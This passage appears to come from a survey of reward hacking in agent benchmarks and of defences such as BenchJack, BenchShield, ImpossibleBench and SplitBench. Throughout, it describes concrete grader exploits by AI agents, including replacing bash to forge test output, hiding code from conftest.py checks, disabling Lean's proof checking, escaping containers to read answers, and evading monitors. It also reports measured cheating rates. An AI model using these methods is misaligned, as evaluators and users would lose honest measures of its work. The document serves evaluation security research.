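3. If someone deletes one check from the grader, at least one test solution exposes the deletion.
4. A person examines every verdict that differs from the expected one and decides whether the grader or the test solution is at fault.
5. Three runs produce the same verdicts.

The third gate is the least obvious. Suppose an evaluator deletes the shop grader's check for customers and no verdict changes. This means that none of the wrong solutions lacked only customers, so the evaluator should then add one that does. The researchers ran all five gates on τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified, but skipped the third and fifth on the two terminal benchmarks they used.

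They needed reliable verdicts because they were testing Veritas, a system that has an AI model write graders from a task's description and environment. They compared its verdicts with the official ones using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The table compares Veritas with the best of seven general-purpose coding harnesses on each benchmark. All of them used the model GLM-5.2, and a missing verdict counted as wrong.

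| Benchmark | Veritas | Best other harness |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.47 | 0.39 |

Veritas led on all four benchmarks by 0.03–0.08, but two runs of the same harness on τ²-bench differed by as much as 0.08. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol instead of GLM-5.2, OpenAI's own Codex harness did better than Veritas on the three benchmarks where the researchers could compare them.

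Veritas's graders would often fail the first of the four tests. On Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, though they rejected the result of doing nothing on 97% of tasks. Official graders more often make the opposite mistake of accepting wrong work. For now, a generated grader is more useful for finding tasks that need review than for deciding whether an agent passes.

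### Finding where to attack

The older of two checklists for benchmark designers is the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025. It covers their two conditions for an ideal benchmark and also how authors report their results. Wang and colleagues published a narrower and more suspicious checklist with BenchJack. Its 30 items cover these areas:

| Area | Items | Example |
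|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 6 | Copy the agent's files out of its environment before inspecting them |
| Handling the agent's output | 4 | Never run text from the agent as code |
| AI judges | 5 | Mark clearly where the agent's text begins and ends |
| Matching answers | 5 | Don't leave crashed tasks out of the score |
| Evaluation logic | 3 | Run an agent that returns nothing on every task |
| Permissions | 5 | Don't give the agent control of the host's Docker service |
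| Adversarial testing | 2 | For each input the grader reads, ask what would happen if the agent controlled it |

None of the 30 items requires the evaluator to run a correct solution, so a grader that rejects good work could satisfy the whole list. It makes sense to use both checklists, because the older one is better for judging whether a benchmark measures the right thing and BenchJack's is better for finding ways an agent might cheat on it. A ticked box may still show only that the evaluator believes the design meets that item.

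A program can look for weaknesses more systematically. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) traces the paths by which an agent can influence its score. It divides an evaluation into six stages: setup, the agent's work, the handover of that work, grading, recording the score, and releasing logs and feedback. Before a run, BenchShield reads the task's files and follows four things through these stages: whatever the agent controls, protected information, failures, and leftovers from earlier runs. It reports a path if, for example, protected information can reach the agent or a crash can be recorded as a pass.

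In one Lean task in Terminal-Bench 3, the grader rebuilt the agent's project in a separate environment, so the agent couldn't access the grader directly. But the agent's submitted files included a setting that switched off Lean's kernel check, and a false proof got full marks. BenchShield traces the agent's influence from the submitted files to the rebuild and then to the verdict. If only that setting were banned, an agent could still influence the verdict through another setting if it found one.

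To test BenchShield, Zheng and colleagues labelled the routes that agents took to cheat in 314 runs. From the task files alone, BenchShield found the complete route in 77–100% of runs, depending on the benchmark, compared with 23–94% for BenchJack. The comparison may favour BenchShield, because the researchers switched off the part of BenchJack that builds exploits and translated its findings into BenchShield's categories. BenchShield's audits cost about $2 per task.

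An agent might never use an open path, so BenchShield also collects evidence from the host machine during a run. In a test with 144 runs, it reached a conclusion on 126 and was right about 121 of them. It flagged three runs as cheating when the agent had not cheated.

The researchers also worked out which paths various protections would have closed. Running the grader in a separate environment would have removed 82–95% of the exposure to four problems: agents seeing protected information, altering the grader, passing it undeclared files and faking the recorded score. None of the protections would have helped when a grader treated a failure as a pass or had a weak criterion. Evaluators therefore still need the second and third tests after isolating the grader.

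### Attack and repair

BenchJack can also help fix the flaws it finds. After it builds a working exploit, a second coding agent reads the exploit and patches the benchmark. BenchJack then attacks again. The loop ends when BenchJack can't find another exploit, or when the remaining flaws would require a redesign.

One round of patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones on all ten benchmarks:

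| Benchmark | Tasks on which the new exploit worked |
|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 (100%) |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 (99%) |
| Terminal-Bench | 228 of 241 (95%) |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 (90%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| NetArena | 3,487 of 5,030 (69%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 171 of 731 (23%) |
| AgentBench | 135 of 903 (15%) |
| OSWorld | 29 of 369 (8%) |
| WebArena | 52 of 812 (6%) |

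Wang and colleagues continued with the last four benchmarks. At first, the share of tasks on which BenchJack could cheat was nearly 100% on three of them and somewhat lower on AgentBench. Within three rounds, that share fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

A patch can stop an exploit by making the task impossible to pass. One of OSWorld's patches gives an automatic zero to tasks that take the expected answer from the agent's virtual machine. This stops the agent from controlling both sides of the comparison, but an honest agent would get zero too. Evaluators should therefore rerun the reference solutions after every patch.

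Most of the benchmarks at the top of the table run the grader in an environment that the agent can change. Patches to these graders rarely last, because they still depend on programs the agent controls. Terminal-Bench's patch placed random markers around the test output and ignored everything outside them. The new exploit replaced bash, the program that runs the testing script, and printed false results between the markers. FrontierSWE's patch searched the machine for a trustworthy copy of Python and accepted one that the agent had saved under another name.

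Patches that look for particular signs of cheating are also easy to evade. The SkillsBench patch deleted suspicious programs smaller than 4 kilobytes, so the exploit padded its programs with comments until they were larger. The SWE-bench Verified patch rejected any change that included a conftest.py file, so the exploit put its code in an ordinary file that the project loads automatically.

Wang and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a patch would hold was whether the data the grader reads came from a different user account, process or container from the agent's. But separation isn't always enough. The patch for MLE-bench moved the test labels off the agent's machine, but the exploit recovered them by matching the test data with the original data on Kaggle. On SWE-bench Pro, the exploit's 23% success rate came entirely from Python tasks. It worked on 171 of those 266 tasks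 (64%) and on none of the other 465.

### Tests that no honest agent can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often ordinary agents cheat, which BenchJack's attacks don't show. It changes the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradict the specification. No correct solution can pass, so any pass is false, and evaluators can tell without reading the transcript.

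Each task has two versions. The one-off version changes one expected value in the tests. For instance, if the task is to count the numbers in a range that meet some condition, a test may expect 3 when the right answer is 2. The conflicting version keeps the correct test and adds another that contradicts it. Under the instructions, agents must not modify the tests, and should stop and explain if the tests are wrong.

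In 2025, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions of LiveCodeBench's shorter problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that checked for a particular test, returned different outputs for the same input on successive calls, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

These rates depend heavily on the set-up. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, although it also lowered honest scores on the original tasks. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% when it could end the attempt by asking for human help, but that option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

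*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives more recent rates. On a set of impossible coding problems, Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time, or 20.0% when its instructions discouraged cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45.0% of the time, or 37.5% when discouraged. The problems and set-up may differ from ImpossibleBench's, so these figures don't show that cheating has declined since 2025.

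Impossible tasks are also useful for testing judges, because the evaluator knows which passes are false. The AI judges that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. Without known cases, a judge's accuracy is hard to measure. In *ProgramBench* (2026), where agents rebuild programs from scratch, nine AI judges flagged cheating on 20–36% of tasks for the three stronger models with internet access, but disagreed with one another on 40–57%. *Truthgate* (2026) tests a system that checks agents against records they can't edit, using passes on impossible tasks as known cheats and passes on the original tasks as known honest runs.

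The altered tests need checking as well. Zhong and colleagues confirmed that both the original solution and an empty one failed each altered SWE-bench test, but both would also fail if the test file didn't run. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark, left out 54 of the 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones because the alterations had broken the test files. A broken file can lower the measured cheating rate, because an agent may be unable to pass even by cheating, or raise it, because an agent may have an innocent reason to edit the file.

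Impossible tasks also fail to detect an important way of cheating, copying the original solution from a project's history. An agent that does this will fail the altered test, just as an honest agent would. A low pass rate is therefore evidence that agents aren't forging results or tailoring their code to the tests, but it doesn't show whether they copy leaked solutions.

### What a clean result means

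Suppose an evaluator runs n independent attacks and all of them fail. If each attack had probability p of success, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% gives an upper bound on p with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Failed attacks | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

A few failed attacks are weak evidence that a criterion is secure. For example, Claude Opus 5's three failed attempts on the repaired Astropy task are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. BenchShield certified none of 60 runs with known cheating as clean, so if those runs were independent, the upper bound on its rate of missing such cheating would be about 5%.

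Attacks are seldom fully independent. Submitting the same conftest.py file 300 times is one test, and 300 sessions with the same model and instructions often produce the same few ideas. Varying the models, instructions and starting hints makes the attempts more independent, but each kind of attacker may then have a different success rate and need its own bound.

Attacks that guided a repair don't count towards n either, because the repair was designed to stop them. This rules out SplitBench's 429 prepared attacks. In the later campaign with new attacks, Houlamy and colleagues found that SplitBench rejected 75% of the completed attempts, and most of the rest exploited weak tests. An evaluator should therefore count attacks that break the grading system separately from those that exploit a weak test.

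The bound also applies only to attackers like those the evaluator tried. On the Terminal-Bench graders that Zeng and colleagues had repaired, Opus 5 succeeded about five times as often with the grader's code as with no hints. The evaluator should give the grader's code to attackers at least as capable as the agents under evaluation, and repeat the attacks when a stronger model comes out.

Even a 1% bound on an attack's success rate may be too loose for a large evaluation. If 10,000 agents attack a grader and each succeeds 1% of the time, about 100 will get a false pass. If the agents can leave each other messages, as OpenAI's agents could in July 2026, one agent's success may be enough for all of them to get a false pass.

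## What a secure criterion still cannot certify

A criterion can survive every attack on its grader and still pass work that doesn't achieve the goal. Houlamy and colleagues measured how often this happens with SplitBench, whose grader keeps the expected answers away from the agent's code. They told Claude Opus 5.5 to get a passing verdict on each of the 180 converted tasks without solving it. It tried each task twice, once with a description of SplitBench's design and once with the task's grading code as well, but never with the hidden data. Safety filters stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. Of the 307 that ran to the end, 64 passed, none of them through a flaw in SplitBench itself:

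| Why the attempt passed | Attacker knew the design | Attacker also had the grading code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tests | 14 | 33 | 47 |
| Public answers | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Faked implementation | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Conversion error | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All causes | 22 | 42 | 64 |

The two conversion errors were ordinary mistakes. One conversion didn't check the server that the agent had to set up, and the other had a comment in the grading code that revealed the answer to the chess task. In the 12 passes from public answers, the attacker remembered the answers from training or found them online. SplitBench can't prevent this because both benchmarks have published their tests. The attacker had instructions to cheat, so 64 in 307 isn't an estimate of how often an ordinary agent would get a false pass.

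### Goals that the tests leave out

One of the 47 weak-test passes came from a Terminal-Bench task that asks the agent to count the tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) in a dataset and write the total to a file. The test passes if the right number appears anywhere in the file. The attacker wrote a file that contained every number below ten million.

This attack tried every value at once, so it didn't have to forge anything or know the expected number, which SplitBench had kept secret. If the test accepted only a file containing a single number, a blind guess in that range would succeed about once in ten million attempts. An agent could improve its odds by estimating the total from the size of the dataset, but its guess would still have to be exactly right.

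Other weak tests are harder to fix. In one task, the agent has to remove a secret from a project's git history, and the test checks that standard git commands no longer show it. The attacker left the secret in place and hid it from those commands. In another, a program has to limit its memory use, but the test relies partly on a line of statistics that the program itself prints, and the attacker made up that line. In a third, the agent has to write a filter that removes scripts from web pages. The attacker's filter rejected any page that contained a script, and the test skipped the rejected pages.

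The 47 passes were spread over 34 tasks, and in 20 of those tasks only the attacker with the grading code succeeded. The original graders also accepted 40 of the 47, and rejected the other seven for reasons unrelated to the attack. Evaluators can fix each of these tests once they know about the problem, but they can't write a check for a requirement nobody has thought of. In the shop with the lost database, for example, each restored order might trigger a new confirmation email. The shop would work perfectly, but 10,000 customers would get emails about orders they placed months ago.

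### The right result by the wrong route

Tests that check every property of the finished work may still not show how the agent produced it. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in Terminal-Bench 3 in which an agent has to work out which telecom records belong together. One agent found the benchmark's public code repository, downloaded the hidden labels, converted them into the required format and passed all ten tests. Another agent worked out the groups from the files it had received and got the same score. A grader that checks only the finished file can't distinguish these runs, however strict it is, because copied labels can be entirely correct.

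The three faked implementations in the SplitBench campaign have a similar cause. SplitBench compares the values that the agent's code returns with the expected ones, but cannot check how the code computed them. One task asks the agent to add moving averages and similar statistics to a data library called narwhals. The attacker's code passed the grader's requests to pandas, another library that already calculates these statistics. The numbers are right, which would satisfy some users but not a developer who wanted narwhals to do the calculation itself. An evaluator who shares that developer's goal could remove pandas from the grading environment so that the shortcut would fail.

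In another of the three, the agent had to make a library reject certain dangerous inputs. The attacker left the library unfixed and took over the small program that SplitBench uses to call it. The attacker's code detected the dangerous inputs and reported that the library had rejected them. Here the wrong route also hid the fact that the task was not done, because any other program that used the library would still have been vulnerable.

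Whether an unexpected route matters depends on what the score is for. In ExploitGym, the share of captured flags that came from the vulnerability named in the task ranged from 36% for GLM-5.1 to 83% for GPT-5.4, so a ranking by flags would overstate some models' ability to exploit the named vulnerability more than others'. In a few cases, an agent decided that the named vulnerability was unusable and searched the program for a new one. ExploitGym describes this as an important sign of capability. It is, but it doesn't help a company decide how urgently to fix the named vulnerability.

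### When the evidence itself is false

A grader can also fail because what it observes is false. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a thought experiment about an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The vault has so many sensors and moving parts that people can't operate it themselves. The system works like this:

1. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions.
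2. People judge whether the predicted video looks good.
3. The system searches for actions whose predicted video people would approve of, and carries them out.

Some series of actions keep the diamond safe, while others replace it with a fake or interfere with the camera and produce a video that looks just as good. People who see only the video have no reason to prefer the actions that keep the diamond safe. Protecting the camera from tampering wouldn't be enough, because a good fake would look like the diamond even on a camera that works perfectly.

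*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt et al., 2023) turns the thought experiment into short Python programs. In each program, a list represents a vault that starts with a diamond in it, and a robber and a protector each run code that may change the list. Three measurements then check whether anything in the vault is as shiny as a diamond, whether anything is as hard as one, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber swaps the diamond for a rock of the same hardness. Earlier code has replaced the functions that report the vault's shine and description, so all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

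Roger and colleagues call this measurement tampering, and they trained language models to detect it. The training data included simple examples in which the measurements were always right, and harder ones in which the models weren't told the true outcome. Four techniques did better than the simple baselines on the diamond programs, but none did on a set of functions that might pass all their tests and still be wrong. That dataset is the most like an evaluator's real problem. The models were small by current standards, and the researchers didn't test the detectors against an AI system that was trying to evade them.

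### Would more sensors help?

Adding sensors helps most when no single trick can fool them all. If an agent has a 10% chance of fooling each of three sensors, and the chances are independent, it fools all three only 0.1% of the time. If one trick fools all of them, the chance stays at 10%. Three cameras pointed at the same fake diamond are therefore little better than one, while a camera, a scale and a test of how the stone conducts heat would be much harder to fool together.

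Extra sensors also help when tampering only partly works, because their readings then disagree. Learning from these disagreements was one of the more successful techniques that Roger and colleagues tried.

Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install many independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on them. A sufficiently sophisticated system might fool them all, and needing ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI seems to them dangerous and unstable. The Alignment Research Center's follow-up on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, considers several improvements. Builders could keep some sensors secret, but the AI might notice them or infer their locations from what the builders had done before. People could ask another AI to design an experiment that would expose any tampering, but the experiment might itself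 involve tampering. In the most extreme example, tiny machines replace everything in the room with copies and fake the result of almost any experiment.

A secret wouldn't prove that the diamond is in the vault either. A chip attached to the diamond could answer random challenges with a secret key. A correct answer would be good evidence that the chip was in the vault, but a thief could remove the chip, leave it there, and take the diamond.

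The Alignment Research Center claims only that these failures are possible, since it is looking for methods that work even in the worst case. Evaluators have an easier problem because they can confine the agent. An agent confined to one virtual machine can't fake the records in a database on another unless it breaks out or finds a way to alter them over the network. Each independent observer gives the agent something else to fake, so adding observers is worthwhile while the confinement holds.

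### Testing an agent that is good at breaking out

Confinement is least reliable when the evaluator is testing hacking skill. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) argues that cheating and competence come from the same ability in such a test. Its example is an invented benchmark, BrokenBench, in which an agent must find vulnerabilities in programs that run in containers. The agent discovers that its container can reach the software that manages all the containers. It starts a new container with extra privileges, reads the answers from the host machine and gets a perfect score without analysing any of the programs.

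They conclude that the evaluation environment has to be more secure than the target. If the target is a carefully reviewed cryptographic library and the benchmark runs on an average Linux system, escaping the container may well be easier than finding a flaw in the library. The problem gets worse as agents improve, because a better hacker is more likely both to solve the hard tasks and to escape. Escaping a badly configured container is weak evidence that an agent can find a subtle flaw in a cryptographic library.

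Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest using money as a rough measure of security. The evaluator tells an agent to cheat and gives it a budget of, say, $10,000. If the agent can't cheat successfully within that budget, and honest agents solve the tasks for less, the honest agents' scores are more likely to reflect real ability. This test is practical, but evaluators need to repeat it with every new model because $10,000 will probably buy a better attack next year.

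BrokenBench also has a false pass that involves no cheating. The agent writes a program to test the target, but the test program has a bug and crashes. The agent attributes the crash to the target, the grader detects the crash, and the agent gets credit for a vulnerability that exists only in its own code.

### Goals without a clear result

A database query can establish whether a shop takes orders, but not whether a research paper is good or advice was wise. The consequences of a paper or advice may take years to appear, and they depend on luck as well as quality. A patient can follow excellent medical advice and still get worse.

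Evaluators can check parts of such work with a program, which can confirm that a paper's sources exist, that its code runs, and that the code produces the published figures. These checks are useful because a paper that fails them usually has serious problems. But an agent could pass all of them with a paper on an unimportant question.

Experts can notice problems that nobody wrote a check for. They can judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion, or whether an adviser ignored the client's most important constraint. They can also say whether a set of automatic checks covers enough of the goal to be useful, which is probably the best use of their time if there are thousands of attempts to grade.

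An expert who reads a report of an experiment can't tell from the text whether the experiment took place. Confirming that requires a witness or an independent record. An agent that learns from expert approval may also get better at persuading experts, whether or not its work improves.

Evaluators can test reviewers the same way they test graders. They can mix in papers with planted errors and count how many of the errors each reviewer finds. They can have several experts score the same work separately, which shows how much a score depends on who gave it. For research, they can pay someone to repeat a random sample of the experiments. These checks give an idea of how much the reviewers miss, but they don't make "good research" a precise criterion.

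### What strict grading costs

Stricter grading can fail honest agents, although the loss seems small with SplitBench. Across two runs with two models, agents passed 525 of 718 attempts under the original graders and 517 of 718 under SplitBench, a difference of about one percentage point. Agents attempted every task afresh each time, so some of that difference is chance.

Hiding the tests from the agent reduces cheating but also lowers honest scores. Zhong and colleagues found that letting agents read the tests without editing them restored the honest scores. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by changing the tests, but it didn't stop agents from writing code that recognised a test and returned the expected result.

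Strict grading can also make a task less realistic. Programmers normally run a project's tests, look things up online and try again when something fails. Preventing agents from doing these things makes cheating harder, but the score then applies to a job that few agents will be asked to do. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, allowing several submissions raised the average honest pass rate from 80% to 83%, but also raised the cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. Whether allowing them is worthwhile depends on whether the evaluator has another way to catch cheating. A secure framework may also exclude whole kinds of work. SplitBench can't grade running services, so a score on its version of Terminal-Bench doesn't cover them.

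Secret tests make results harder to check, because outsiders can't find the faulty ones. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading its tests. Changing the tasks often also makes results harder to interpret, because this year's scores can't be compared with last year's. Never changing them is worse, at least in security. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that researchers kept using intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s for more than a decade, although the data were obsolete within two years. They propose keeping a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and adding a second set based on recent vulnerabilities.

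An evaluator can reduce the conflict by publishing the grading code and a hash of the hidden data before the evaluation, then publishing the data after retiring the tasks. Outsiders can then confirm that nobody changed the answers in between. SplitBench also stores the evidence from every test case, so its operator can recompute a verdict without rerunning the agent.

### Blocking a cheat is not measuring it

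A secure grader makes cheating fail, which makes it harder to learn how often an agent would cheat. The rate of false passes from cheating is a product:

P(false pass by cheating) = P(the agent tries) × P(the attempt succeeds)

Suppose one agent tries to cheat in 40% of its runs and another never does. If the grader blocks every attempt, both have a false-pass rate of zero, and the benchmark ranks them fairly by skill. They could still behave very differently on a company's server, where the only check may be a busy manager reading the agent's summary. The evaluator can detect this difference only by counting cheating attempts, including failed ones.

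Cheating is easy to count on impossible tasks because every pass is a cheat. But these tasks also give the agent an unusually strong reason to cheat, since it has no honest way to pass. The instructions can add to the pressure. Zhong and colleagues tried four versions of the instructions on programming problems with contradictory tests. The loosest told agents not to modify the tests, but also to follow the specification and pass every test, which was impossible. The strictest told them to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. Between the loosest and strictest versions, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from more than 85% to 33%.

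A cheating rate therefore describes a model in a particular situation. A high rate on impossible tasks doesn't mean that the model cheats on tasks it can do, but it is still useful to know because people sometimes set impossible tasks by accident, as happened with ExploitGym. The rate also depends on skill, since a weak model that tries to rig the tests and always fails gets the same rate as one that never tries. This may partly explain why Zhong and colleagues generally found higher cheating rates among more capable models. To separate a model's inclination to cheat from the pressure of a hard task, an evaluator could leave the same harmless opportunity to cheat in tasks that range from easy to impossible, and record every attempt to use it, including failed ones.

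### Secure design, monitoring and honest models

People who favour secure design can argue that it requires the least trust in the agent. A forged test report fails whether the agent is honest, careless or hostile, and nobody has to read a transcript to determine the agent's intent. Abdelnabi and colleagues call such measures outer protections, as opposed to inner protections, which rely on the agent's training to keep it on the intended task. They think current security benchmarks depend almost entirely on inner protections.

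It makes sense to prevent forgery before repairing weak tests, because a single forgery can make every task in a benchmark worthless, while an evaluator can repair weak tests one at a time. Once forgery is prevented, the remaining false passes also show which tests need work. The 47 weak-test passes are still the best argument against putting most of the effort into secure design. A well-protected grader with a weak test may even do more harm than a poorly protected one, because people are more likely to believe its scores.

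Monitoring can show how an agent reached a result as well as the result itself. According to Houlamy and colleagues, a reviewer could have spotted the three faked implementations, since the transcripts and saved files contained the code that took over the grader's helper program. Monitoring is much more accurate when it uses evidence from outside the agent's environment. Zheng and colleagues found that BenchShield, which uses such evidence, was right 96% of the time, compared with 36% for a detector that read only transcripts.

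A monitor may work well only until agents have a reason to evade it. If a company retrains its models whenever the monitor catches them, the cheating that survives will tend to be the kind the monitor misses. The company can avoid this by keeping the monitor's findings out of training, but then it can't use them to correct the models directly.

Training models to be honest would help in places that no evaluator controls, such as a customer's server, where there is no SplitBench and often nobody reads the logs. Such training may already have had some effect. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, even though they were more capable.

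Christiano and colleagues explain why this approach could fail without anyone noticing. Suppose people train a model to answer questions about the vault, using cases in which they are sure of the right answer. The model could learn to report what it knows about the diamond, or it could learn to predict what a person would conclude from the video. Both strategies give the same answers throughout training, so training does not obviously favour the honest one. If people sometimes label an example wrongly, training favours the other, which reproduces their mistakes. The strategies give different answers only when the video fools people, and in those cases people can't supply the right answer.

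In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center instead looks for a way to tell whether a model predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault or only that it will appear to, for instance by examining whether the model expects a good picture for the usual reasons. Until something like that works, evaluators can test a model's honesty only where they know more than the model thinks they do. For example, they could check the result of a job with a witness the model doesn't know about, then ask the model whether it finished the job.
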